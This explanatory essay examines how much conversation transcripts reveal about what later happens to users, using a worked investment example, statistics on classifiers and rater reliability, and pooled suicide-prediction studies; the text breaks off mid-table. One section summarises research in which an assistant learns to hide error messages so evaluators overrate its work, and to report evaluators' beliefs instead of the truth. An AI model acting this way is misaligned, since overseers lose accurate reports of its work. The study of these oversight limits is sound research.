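# What Conversation Transcripts Can and Cannot Show About What Happened to the User

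## What a transcript records and what it leaves out

A transcript contains only the written exchange between a user and an AI system. Most oversight of AI assistants relies on transcripts. An overseer, meaning any person or model that reviews conversations to judge or correct the system, reads what the user typed and what the assistant answered, and decides whether something went wrong. Often the overseer is most concerned with the outcome, but the transcript usually ends before it occurs. An outcome is what happens to the user in the world after the conversation, such as a recovery, a financial loss or a suicide attempt.

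Two users can have identical transcripts but different outcomes. Suppose two people each ask a chatbot, in the same words, how to start investing their savings when they have no experience and fear making a mistake. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) includes this question in a test set based on the kind of thing people ask on Reddit. The chatbot tells both to buy a cheap fund that holds shares in many companies, expect its price to fall now and then, leave the money alone for years, and keep some cash for emergencies. This is sound general advice. The first saver has a steady income, while the second has only enough savings to pay next month's rent and no other money. Both put everything into the fund, and three weeks later share prices drop by a tenth. The first saver waits, but the second sells at a loss and comes up short on the rent.

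### Why the same text can precede different outcomes

Both savers did the same thing with the same advice, but their outcomes differed mostly because only one of them could afford to wait out the fall. A similar pattern appears in mental health, at least in simulation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) audited chatbots with simulated users and found that the same user intent could be relatively safe alongside one vulnerability and harmful alongside another.

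The second saver could have mentioned the rent, but people often leave such details out. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 people to write the prompts they would send to a chatbot for help with spending and investing. *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that only 6% mentioned liquidity, meaning how quickly they could get at their money, while 83% of the models' replies did. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that around 40% of the prompt writers had less than $10,000 saved, and that those with low financial literacy conveyed less about their finances than the others. So a transcript that doesn't mention rent is weak evidence that the user has no rent problem. What users do disclose can also be too vague to help, since "some savings" could mean $500 or $50,000.

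A transcript also leaves out what the user does with the reply. The second saver's rent would have been safe if they had taken the line about emergency cash seriously. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with the model GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those people said they had followed its advice. People were somewhat more likely to follow the advice when the conversation had a higher density of suggestions, but the length of the chatbot's messages did not predict whether they would. Even very different transcripts may be followed by similar behaviour. In an experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, chats with AI and human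 advisers read very differently, yet neither group's donations to charity differed significantly from those of people who got no advice.

Other people and later events also affect the outcome. A sister might lend the second saver the money, or the landlord might agree to wait. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the school grades of children in that study at 15 from survey data gathered up to age 9. One girl, whom the paper calls Bella, had a settled early childhood, but her father died and she later dropped out of high school. No survey at age 9 could have recorded his death, because it hadn't happened yet. Lundberg and colleagues call people "observationally identical" if they look the same on every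 recorded fact. The two savers are observationally identical to anyone who has only their transcripts.

The last reason is chance. If share prices had risen by a tenth in those three weeks, the second saver would have paid the rent with a little left over. An overseer with both savers' bank statements could not have known which way prices would go.

### Who reads transcripts, and for what

Classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "possible self-harm" and "nothing of concern", process the largest volume of transcripts. Anthropic runs one on conversations with its assistant Claude. When it detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, a banner directs the user to a helpline or other human support. The decision takes little time or computation, and a mistaken banner does the user little harm.

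At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then assess it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says these staff decide whether the activity breaks the company's policies "and/or indicates that a user may carry out an act of violence", and that they can look at surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time. Google's human reviewers help improve its models by assessing whether replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggesting better ones, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that an outside reviewer who suspects money trouble, for example, cannot look through the account for signs of it.

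LLM judges, which are large language models instructed to score conversations or replies, do much of the grading in tests before and after a model's release. At Anthropic, one model acts out a worrying scenario with Claude over dozens of exchanges, a second model grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades.

Finally, some raters label transcripts for use in training. A label is a judgment about a conversation or reply, such as "safe" or a score from 1 to 5. Developers use labels to train safety classifiers and reward models. A reward model learns to predict what human raters prefer, and developers use its scores to train the assistant. A rater's mistake about the savers can therefore affect replies that the rater never sees. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that in mental health the consequences of a reply unfold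 over months and years, "invisible at evaluation time", and that the same reply may help one user and harm another because of characteristics that evaluators cannot observe.

Reading a user's other conversations helps fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the example of a conversation that looks benign until it is read beside an earlier one with signs of harmful intent. The company now has a model write short notes on serious safety concerns, which carry over to later conversations for a limited time. But if the second saver never mentioned rent in any conversation, the notes won't mention it either.

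### Writing down the question first

Before reading anything, a reviewer should write down the outcome, the person, the time window and the comparison. Lundberg and colleagues define a prediction task similarly, by the facts recorded about a person, an outcome measured later, and the sample of people from whom the predictor learns. They call the time between the facts and the outcome the time horizon. The comparison matters when the question is what difference the assistant made.

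For the savers, the note might define the outcome as a missed rent payment within 60 days of the conversation. It would cover anyone who asks how to start investing and has less than a month's expenses apart from the money they want to invest, and it would compare them with similar people whose assistant first asked whether they had bills coming up. Writing this down shows the reviewer that the transcript lacks two facts they need, how much other money the user had and whether the user paid the rent. A reviewer who asked only "Was this advice harmful?" would have missed both gaps.

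The period over which an outcome is measured can change the answer on its own. Charles, another child in the interviews, attended an online school and mostly did well. In the one term whose grades the study recorded, he took his classes in the basement, where he often played video games. The best available prediction had put his grade average at 3.15 out of 4, and he reported 1.75. His mother then moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. A year later, the same prediction might have been fairly accurate. Similarly, a study that followed the savers for 60 days would record the missed rent, but one that followed them for ten years would mostly record how share prices did.

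Leaving out the comparison is probably the more serious mistake. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of the treatment group reported following advice from their conversation, but so did 59.5% of the control group, who had chatted with the same model about their hobbies and interests. The difference is about 16 percentage points, which is still large but much smaller than 75.6% suggests on its own.

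### Three questions that reviewers confuse

A reviewer can easily answer one of these questions and believe they have answered another: whether the assistant behaved well, whether the user will come to harm, and whether the reply caused the harm.

The example of the two savers shows that the assistant's conduct, the user's outcome and the reply's effect on that outcome are separate matters. The assistant gave the second saver sound general advice, and the saver still missed the rent. If it had told the first saver to put everything into one company's shares and the shares had doubled, the advice would still have been bad. If the second saver had already settled on the fund after a friend's tip and only wanted reassurance, the loss would have come after the reply but would have happened without it.

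Review procedures can mix questions about what a transcript contains with questions about what happens outside it. OpenAI's reviewers judge what someone wrote and predict what that person may do in the same review. On Google's list of faults, "harmful" could mean that a reply contained something dangerous or that it hurt someone.

Transcripts are most useful for judging what the assistant did. If an assistant tells a saver that a share fund cannot lose money, a reviewer can mark the statement as false without knowing who asked, because it is false for every saver. Working instructions for a weapon can be judged in much the same way. It is harder to say whether the assistant should have asked about upcoming bills before it answered, because that depends on how many people who send this message are in the second saver's position. Kempermann and colleagues found that an LLM judge scored the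 same replies as less safe when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable. Anthropic, writing about conversations on suicide and self-harm, acknowledges that users' intentions are "often genuinely ambiguous" and that the right response is not always clear-cut.

For all the reasons above, the text is usually not enough to predict whether this user will come to harm. It can still raise or lower a reader's estimate of the risk. A message that reads "this is my rent money" would raise that estimate a great deal.

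Whether the reply caused the harm depends on what the same user would have done after a different reply or no reply, which a transcript of one conversation does not record. Comparing randomised groups can answer this on average. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, reviewers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful (a filter had blocked those messages), and most people followed the advice. At follow-up, their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies, which nobody could have learned by reading the transcripts.

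Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Because transcripts often leave out a user's values and actions, they mainly rated the potential for such harm, and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Some users did send messages the assistant had drafted and come back to say "it wasn't me", and the models found signs that a user had actually taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues treat their figures for actual harm as likely lower bounds, since users who regret following advice may never return to say so. When users do express regret, I think it is good evidence of a bad outcome but weaker evidence of what caused it.

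### The statistics of flags and scores

Suppose that 10,000 people use an assistant and 100 of them later come to some particular harm. The base rate is how common the outcome is in the whole group, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. A classifier reads all the transcripts and flags some of the users. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged:

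sensitivity = flagged cases ÷ all cases

specificity = unflagged non-cases ÷ all non-cases

Say the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity 95%. The classifier then flags 80 of the 100 people who come to harm. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 who do not, which is 495 people. An overseer looking at the 575 flags wants the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome:

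positive predictive value = flagged cases ÷ everyone flagged = 80 ÷ 575 ≈ 14%

So about six flags in seven are false alarms, from a classifier whose two headline figures look respectable. The general formula shows why:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When the outcome is rare, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first. With a base rate of 10%, the same classifier would have a positive predictive value of 64%.

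Scores from raters need two further ideas. Reliability is consistency. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters score the same items, usually with a correction for the agreement that chance alone would produce. For two raters who sort replies into categories, a common measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two reviewers each call 90% of replies safe, they will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate replies to mental health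 prompts and got values between 0.087 and 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40.

A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and raters can agree perfectly on a score that isn't valid. Ten reviewers might all rate the savers' reply 5 out of 5 for safety. That score may be right as a rating of general advice, but it is useless for predicting missed rent because it is the same for both savers.

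Published checks on LLM judges mostly compare one reader's judgments with another's. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, on a scale with only four levels. Kempermann and colleagues claim only face validity for their judge, meaning that its reasoning looks sensible on inspection, and say it still needs checking against experts. OpenAI reports that its notes on earlier conversations improved safe responses by 39% in tests on suicide and self-harm. Those tests measured how often the model gave the intended reply. Anyone who uses the figure to track users' safety is using a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome of interest. Testing how well the proxy works would require an outcome signal, a measurement of the outcome from outside the conversation, such as a follow-up survey or a health record.

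## How much the text could tell a perfect reader

A perfect reader would be an overseer who never misreads a message and knows, for every possible transcript, what share of the users behind it later came to harm. Even this reader couldn't tell the two savers apart, because their transcripts are the same, and would have to give both the same probability of missing the rent. No model or human reviewer can improve on that without information from outside the text.

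### The best estimate from the text

Let X be the transcript, and let Y be 1 if the user comes to harm within the chosen time window and 0 if not. The most an overseer can know about Y from the text is P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of harm among users with exactly this transcript. Lundberg and colleagues make the same point about the children in their study. For people who are identical on every recorded fact, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average outcome.

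Suppose that 1,000 users send the same message about investing their savings and get the same reply. Twenty of them have no other money, and 30% of those twenty come to harm by missing the rent. Only 0.1% of the other 980 do. The expected number of missed payments is

20 × 0.30 + 980 × 0.001 = 6 + 0.98 = 6.98

or about 0.7% of the 1,000. So the perfect reader gives everyone a 0.7% chance of harm. This is correct for the group, but it is about 43 times too low for the twenty and seven times too high for everyone else. One added fact, whether the user has other money, splits the estimate into 30% and 0.1%.

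The text alone gives a reviewer no reason to flag one of these users over another. A reviewer who also has the added fact can flag the twenty and expect to catch six of the seven cases. Most of the flags would still be false alarms, as is usual with rare events.

Lundberg and colleagues use a standard formula to separate the error that a better reader could remove from the error that would remain:

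expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the average variance of the outcome among people who share the same recorded facts. Learning error is the average squared gap between the reader's estimate and the true average for each such group. A perfect reader has no learning error. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p), so the irreducible error for the 1,000 users is 0.00698 × 0.99302, or about 0.0069. Once the reader knows who has other money, it falls to

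0.02 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0052

The added fact therefore removes about a quarter of the irreducible error. Most of the remaining error comes from the group of twenty, because nobody knows which six of them will miss the rent.

A reviewer who measured only accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, would see no improvement from the added fact. The best guess for every user is "no harm" with or without the fact, because even a 30% chance of harm is less than half. That guess is right 99.3% of the time.

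Lundberg and colleagues trace irreducible error to events that happen after the facts are recorded, to facts that nobody recorded, and to facts recorded too coarsely. All three affect the two savers.

### More analysis of the same text

An LLM judge can write pages of reasoning about a transcript before it gives a score, and a company can average the scores of ten judges. Neither step gets past the limit. Call the final judgment J. If J depends only on X, perhaps with some randomness added, then

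I(Y; J) ≤ I(Y; X)

I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This result, the data-processing inequality, holds because J is connected to the outcome only through the transcript, so anyone who has the transcript learns nothing more about the outcome from J.

X is the same for all 1,000 users, so neither X nor a judge's scores can hold any information about which of them will miss the rent. If the judge gives one of these users a 2 for safety and another a 5, the difference is noise.

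A judge may have learned in training that people who ask beginners' questions about investing often have little money in reserve. This can bring its estimate closer to the true 0.7%, but the judge still can't identify the twenty. If the judge also receives the user's account history, the limit is different because the judge is no longer working from X alone.

The inequality also does not account for the work of extracting information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that processing data can create information that an observer with limited computing power can use. Suppose a user mentions a payday in one message and, forty messages later, the date the rent is due. A hurried reviewer may not notice that the rent is due before payday, while a model that lists all the dates would. That fact was already in X, so the model gets closer to the limit without exceeding it. Better readers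 are still useful wherever current ones miss such facts.

### Whether the reply caused the harm

Even a reader who knew every user's finances and every outcome often could not tell whom the reply had harmed. Each user has two potential outcomes, one with the reply and one without it, and at most one of them happens. A randomised trial can measure the reply's average effect, but *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that it does not reveal how many individuals the reply harmed.

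Let a be the share of users who would do well with the reply and b the share who would do well without it. A large, perfectly run trial measures both. Let h be the share harmed by the reply, who would do well without it and badly with it, and g the share helped, who would do badly without it and well with it.

Everyone harmed would do well without the reply, so h cannot be larger than b. Everyone harmed does badly with the reply, so h cannot be larger than 1 − a either. The average effect is the share helped minus the share harmed, a − b = g − h. Since g cannot be negative, h must be at least b − a. Together these give

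max(0, b − a) ≤ h ≤ min(b, 1 − a)

If a trial finds that half of users do well with the reply and half do well without it, h can be anything from 0 to 50%. The table shows three populations that would all produce this result.

| Population | Do well either way | Harmed by the reply | Helped by the reply | Do badly either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply affects nobody | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
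| The two potential outcomes are unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The reply affects everybody | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A larger trial would not distinguish the three populations, because they would still produce the same data. Kallus proves that these are the tightest possible bounds when nothing else is known about the users. A treatment can therefore do a good deal of harm and still show no average effect in a trial. In the trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues, for instance, average well-being was no better after the advice than after a chat about hobbies. The advice may have had no effect on anyone's well-being, or it may have helped some people and hurt others.

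Facts about the users can narrow the range for the share harmed. Suppose half of the users have emergency savings, and 90% of them do well with the reply and 70% without it. Among the other half, 10% do well with the reply and 30% without it. Overall, 50% still do well either way, but the bounds can now be calculated separately for each half. The share harmed is between 0 and 10% among users with savings, and between 20% and 30% among those without. Averaged across all users, it is between 10% and 20%. The trial therefore shows that the reply harmed at least one user in ten, which could not be determined from the overall averages.

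When a harm is rare, the share of users the reply could have harmed falls within a narrow range. If 0.7% of users miss the rent with the reply and 0.7% would miss it without, the reply can have harmed at most 0.7% of them. But this is little use to someone reviewing the seven missed payments among 1,000 users who got the reply, because the trial can't show whether the reply caused all, some or none of them.

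### Training on partial views

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare pairs of examples of an assistant's behaviour, and developers train the assistant on their preferences. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what can go wrong when the evaluators see only part of what happened.

They assume one evaluator with fixed values, which give a total worth to every possible course of events. The evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log, and has beliefs about which courses of events could have produced it. From these beliefs they work out the observation's expected worth. Shown two observations, o and o′, they choose between them with some randomness:

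P(prefers o) = σ(β × [expected worth given o − expected worth given o′])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a larger β makes the choices more consistent. The learning system gets unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose this way, but they call the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

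In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 to the evaluator, and installing both is worth 11. If the drivers are installed but the CUDA installation fails with a visible error, the result is worth −4. A hidden failure is worse, and this illustration uses a value of −9 for it.

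Suppose the evaluator sees a log that confirms the drivers and contains nothing else. Either the assistant stopped there, or it failed to install CUDA and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely, the log's expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, which is higher than the −4 for an honest error message. If the installation succeeds half the time, the two ways of working compare as follows.

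| How the assistant works | True average worth | Average worth to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hides errors | 1 | 5 |

Training on this evaluator's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, it would learn to show them only if the evaluator thought a hidden failure was more than 50% likely.

In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the assistant scores better by making the evaluator overestimate its work. They also describe overjustification, in which the assistant gives up something of real value to show that it did well. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observation, an assistant must do at least one of these whenever training favours its behaviour over the truly best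 behaviour.

Lang and colleagues show that modelling what the evaluator believes does not always fix this, even with perfect knowledge of those beliefs and unlimited comparisons. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback depends only on the average of their values. The evaluator would make the same choices if both cases were worth 11 as if success with errors shown were worth 1 and success with errors suppressed were worth 21. A learning system that settled on the second pair of values would again teach the assistant to hide errors.

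In general, the evaluator's choices determine their values only up to a constant and a remaining ambiguity, which Lang and colleagues write as

ker B ∩ im Γ

The first part, ker B, contains every change to the values that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. The second, im Γ, contains the changes that could come from giving rewards to individual steps. If the two parts share only the zero change, the ambiguity disappears. A system that knew the evaluator's beliefs learned the best behaviour in three of four small simulated cases where standard training had failed. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity had remained.

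The same reasoning applies if the hidden part is the user's life after the conversation. A rater who reads the investment transcript without knowing who sent it must average over savers with and without other money. Nobody could work out from that rating alone how good the rater thinks the reply is for each kind of saver. Ratings of transcripts in which users describe their finances might make this possible.

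Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain when extra examples of this kind are enough. They describe an evaluator's beliefs as a list of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security flaw. In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since the evaluator never knowingly rates flawed code, the ratings are consistent with either liking or hating security flaws. Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity. But the learning system needs information about which flaws the evaluator noticed, which may be hard to get in practice.

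*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also finds that even when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the evaluator's judgments are equally consistent with a goal of reporting the truth and a goal of reporting whatever the evaluator believes. An assistant that had learned the second goal would report incorrectly only in new situations where the evaluator was mistaken.

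Experimental evidence also suggests that ratings given straight after a conversation can miss what happens next. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on judgments made at the end of the conversation and another on judgments made after seeing how a simulated purchase turned out. They then had 200 people try one or the other. Each person needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and relied on the chatbot to find out which products had it.

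| Average result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buyers rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgments, ratings given right after the chat did not correlate significantly with how useful the choice turned out to be. The immediate ratings failed to distinguish the chatbots even in this easy case, where the purchases were hypothetical and people learned the result within the same session, unlike a missed rent payment weeks later.

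### Rates across many users

An estimate that is nearly useless for one saver can be very good for a large group. If 100,000 people send the investment message and the risks stay the same, the expected number of missed payments is 698. If the users' outcomes are independent, the actual number will fall between about 650 and 750 roughly 95% of the time. An overseer could use this estimate to decide whether the assistant should ask about upcoming bills, without knowing which users will miss a rent payment.

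In this case the outcomes are not really independent, since a fall in share prices affects all the fund's buyers at once. The number of missed payments would vary much more between periods than the calculation suggests. A reviewer who wants a reliable rate would need to follow users through both good and bad months.

The rate also depends on who sends the message. If 60 of every 1,000 senders had no other money, instead of 20, the rate would rise from 0.7% to 1.9% even though the text stayed the same. So an overseer has to measure outcomes for at least a sample of users, and measure them again when the mix of users changes. The overseer can also use that sample to correct a judge's estimates for everyone else.

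Lang and colleagues describe an extreme version of the same idea. An evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about its effects could correctly judge its average worth without observing anything. They call this unrealistic, but it shows that a reviewer who can't judge an individual case may still be able to judge the assistant's behaviour overall.

### Longer histories and better questions

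The limit depends on the information used to make the prediction, and an overseer can often change that information. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling an outcome unpredictable just because current data don't predict it. In their view, error is irreducible only relative to the information in use, and researchers can never be sure they have reached the true limit. Lundberg and colleagues partly agree. They say that irreducible error falls only when the task changes, but they count adding facts about people as a change to the task.

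A longer history might help a great deal with the 1,000 users. Suppose that half of the twenty with no other money had said so in earlier conversations. A reader with access to those conversations would give each of these ten users a 30% chance of harm. For the other 990, including the ten who never mentioned having no other money, the estimate would fall from 0.7% to about 0.4%, because silence about money would be weak evidence that a user has some.

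More data do not always help this much. The researchers who tried to predict children's grades had 12,942 recorded facts and could learn from the grades of 2,121 children. Their best attempt scored 0.19, where 0 is no better than guessing the average for every child and 1 is perfect prediction. A better method or a larger sample might have removed some of the remaining 81% of the error. But when Lundberg and colleagues interviewed the families, they did not find a short list of missing questions that would have improved the predictions much.

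The investment case looks more promising because one known fact matters so much: whether the user will need the money for bills. The assistant could ask each user, and the answer would become part of the transcript. If all 1,000 answered truthfully, the perfect reader could identify the twenty, and the assistant could give them different advice. If they bought the fund anyway, the reader still couldn't tell which of them would miss the rent, because that would depend partly on later changes in share prices.

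## How well stated suicidal thoughts predict suicide

A reviewer can't tell from the investment message which savers will miss the rent, because none of them mentioned it. A user who writes "I keep thinking about killing myself" has stated the danger, and psychiatric data can help show whether such a statement predicts the outcome much better. For decades, clinicians have asked patients about suicidal thoughts (suicidal ideation) and recorded their answers, and death registers show which of those patients later died by suicide.

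### What the pooled studies found

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded both whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. The studies included about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. Fifty-eight studies were of current or former psychiatric patients, and the other 13 covered people in settings such as general practice, the armed forces and prisons.

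People who had expressed suicidal thoughts were more likely to die by suicide, with an odds ratio of 3.41. This means their odds of suicide, the number who died by suicide divided by the number who didn't, were 3.41 times those of people who had not expressed such thoughts. But about six in ten of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment (a sensitivity of 41%). Of the people who did not die by suicide, 86% had not expressed them (the specificity).

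| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Other | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |
| All | 41% | 86% | 1.7% |

Over an average follow-up of 9.1 years, only about 1 in 26 psychiatric patients who disclosed suicidal thoughts died by suicide, as did about 1 in 330 people who disclosed them in other settings. These positive predictive values come from the 29 studies that followed a group of people forward. The other 42 studies couldn't provide them because they started from people who had died and chose survivors for comparison, so the researchers set the share of deaths themselves.

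McHugh and colleagues expected suicidal thoughts to predict suicide better outside psychiatric settings, where people have fewer other problems that could obscure the link. They found no good evidence of this. The odds ratios were similar, at 3.23 in psychiatric settings and 3.86 elsewhere. Psychiatric patients are more likely to voice suicidal thoughts, so using these thoughts as a test flags a larger share of both those who will die by suicide and those who won't.

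A stated plan seems to predict suicide more strongly than a stated thought. The odds ratio was 8.51 in studies that recorded plans or threats, compared with about 3 in studies that recorded a wish to die or unspecified suicidal thoughts. The higher figure comes from only four studies, but the difference is large and makes clinical sense.

The results behind these averages varied widely. The odds ratio was 0.28 in one study and 81 in another, and sensitivity ranged from 0 to 97%. McHugh and colleagues calculate that the true odds ratio in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.42 and 28.1, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the spread. Diagnosis, which transcripts often leave out, may explain part of it. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* describes an earlier meta-analysis in which suicidal thoughts were linked to suicide among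 patients with schizophrenia and related conditions, but not significantly among patients with mood disorders.

### One million people

Most users of a general-purpose chatbot are not psychiatric patients, so the non-psychiatric figures are the closer match. Take one million people of whom 150 die by suicide within a year. This is roughly the American rate: according to The Pew Charitable Trusts, more than 49,000 people in the United States died by suicide in 2022. With a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 96%, the test flags

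0.22 × 150 = 33 people who die by suicide

0.04 × 999,850 ≈ 40,000 people who do not

| Group | People | Suicides within the year | Suicides per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40,027 | 33 | 824 |
| Not flagged | 959,973 | 117 | 122 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 150 | 150 |

For each flagged person who dies, the test flags about 1,200 who survive the year. The number of flags is realistic. Pew estimates that more than 250 Americans seriously considered suicide for each one who died by it, or at least 37,500 people in this example. The positive predictive value is 0.08%. McHugh and colleagues report a higher value, 0.3%, mainly because their studies counted deaths over several years.

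If a person discloses suicidal thoughts, the estimated risk of suicide rises from 150 per million to 824, about five and a half times as high. If they don't, it falls only to 122, a drop of less than a fifth. A reviewer therefore learns much more from a disclosure than from its absence, but in both cases the person will almost certainly be alive a year later.

### Why the figures transfer only loosely to chatbots

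The studies mostly recorded suicidal thoughts once, at the start of a long follow-up, whereas a chatbot user may mention them every night for months, or for the first time an hour before acting on them. Some patients presumably got treatment because they disclosed suicidal thoughts. If that treatment prevented deaths, the thoughts would predict suicide less well in these studies than among people who got no help.

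People also mean different things by the same words. Millner, Lee and Nock (2015), in *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, asked more than 1,500 people online whether they had ever had suicidal thoughts, and then asked what those thoughts were. Of those who said yes, 8.8% described thoughts outside the standard definition. Of those who said they had attempted suicide, 11.3% described something that didn't meet the standard definition of an attempt. Chatbot users also mention suicide when they write fiction, make dark jokes or ask on behalf of friends.

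How well a flag predicts suicide also depends on its threshold. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT has 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people. This category is narrower than "any suicidal thoughts" and closer to the plans that had the stronger link with suicide.

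Even so, by a rough calculation, at most about one in 900 of the people flagged in a given week would die by suicide that week. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* puts suicides worldwide at over 700,000 a year, in a population of about 8 billion. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate, about 1,500 of them would die in an average week. The figure of one in 900 assumes that all 1,500 were among the 1.35 million people flagged that week. If some of them were not flagged, the share would be lower.

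The closest precedent for a chatbot may be MindSpot, an Australian digital mental health service. *Circumstances of suicide after registration with a national digital mental health service* examined coroners' reports on 90 former MindSpot patients who died by suicide. Nearly all had seen a clinician in person after their contact with MindSpot. Other events had also intervened, especially bereavement and substance use. Like the death of Bella's father, these events came after the record ended, and MindSpot could not have predicted them through its safety protocols.

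### What patients had told their doctors

Suicidal thoughts are so common among patients in some services that they do little to identify who will die by suicide. Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, surveyed 1,000 of 3,045 referrals to a Scottish psychiatric service. Staff recorded suicidal thoughts, including wanting to be dead, in 76.4% of emergency presentations and 33.4% of routine referrals. Two of the 3,045 patients died by suicide during the episode of care that followed. Hayward and colleagues put the positive predictive value of suicidal thoughts at 0.16%.

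The study included only two deaths, too few to tell whether suicidal thoughts raised the risk at all (odds ratio 6.07, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 126). About half of all referrals reported such thoughts, which is why a hospital can't admit everyone who does.

Hayward and colleagues also compare American survey answers with death records. In 2021, 6% of people aged 18 to 25 said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with 1.6% of those aged 65 and over. Yet the suicide rate was 17.5 per 100,000 among men in the younger group and 40 per 100,000 among white men aged 75 and over. An overseer who judged each age group's suicide risk by how often its members mention suicide could easily rank the groups in the wrong order.

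A Swedish project reviewed the medical records of people who died by suicide in 2015. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* (Sellin, Waern and colleagues, 2025) covered people who had received specialist care for a physical illness in the last two years of their lives. *Last general practitioner consultation during the final month of life* (Palmqvist Öberg, Probert Lindström and colleagues, 2024) covered those who had seen a GP within 30 days of their death. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* (Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues, 2026) covered those who died within three months of leaving a psychiatric hospital, and examined the notes from their last inpatient consultation with a doctor. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults* (Hansson, Johnsson and colleagues, 2024) covered everyone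 under 25.

| Review | People who died | Suicidal thoughts noted | Plans noted | Elevated risk noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellin and colleagues | 468 | 8.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Palmqvist Öberg and colleagues | 238 | – | – | 6% |
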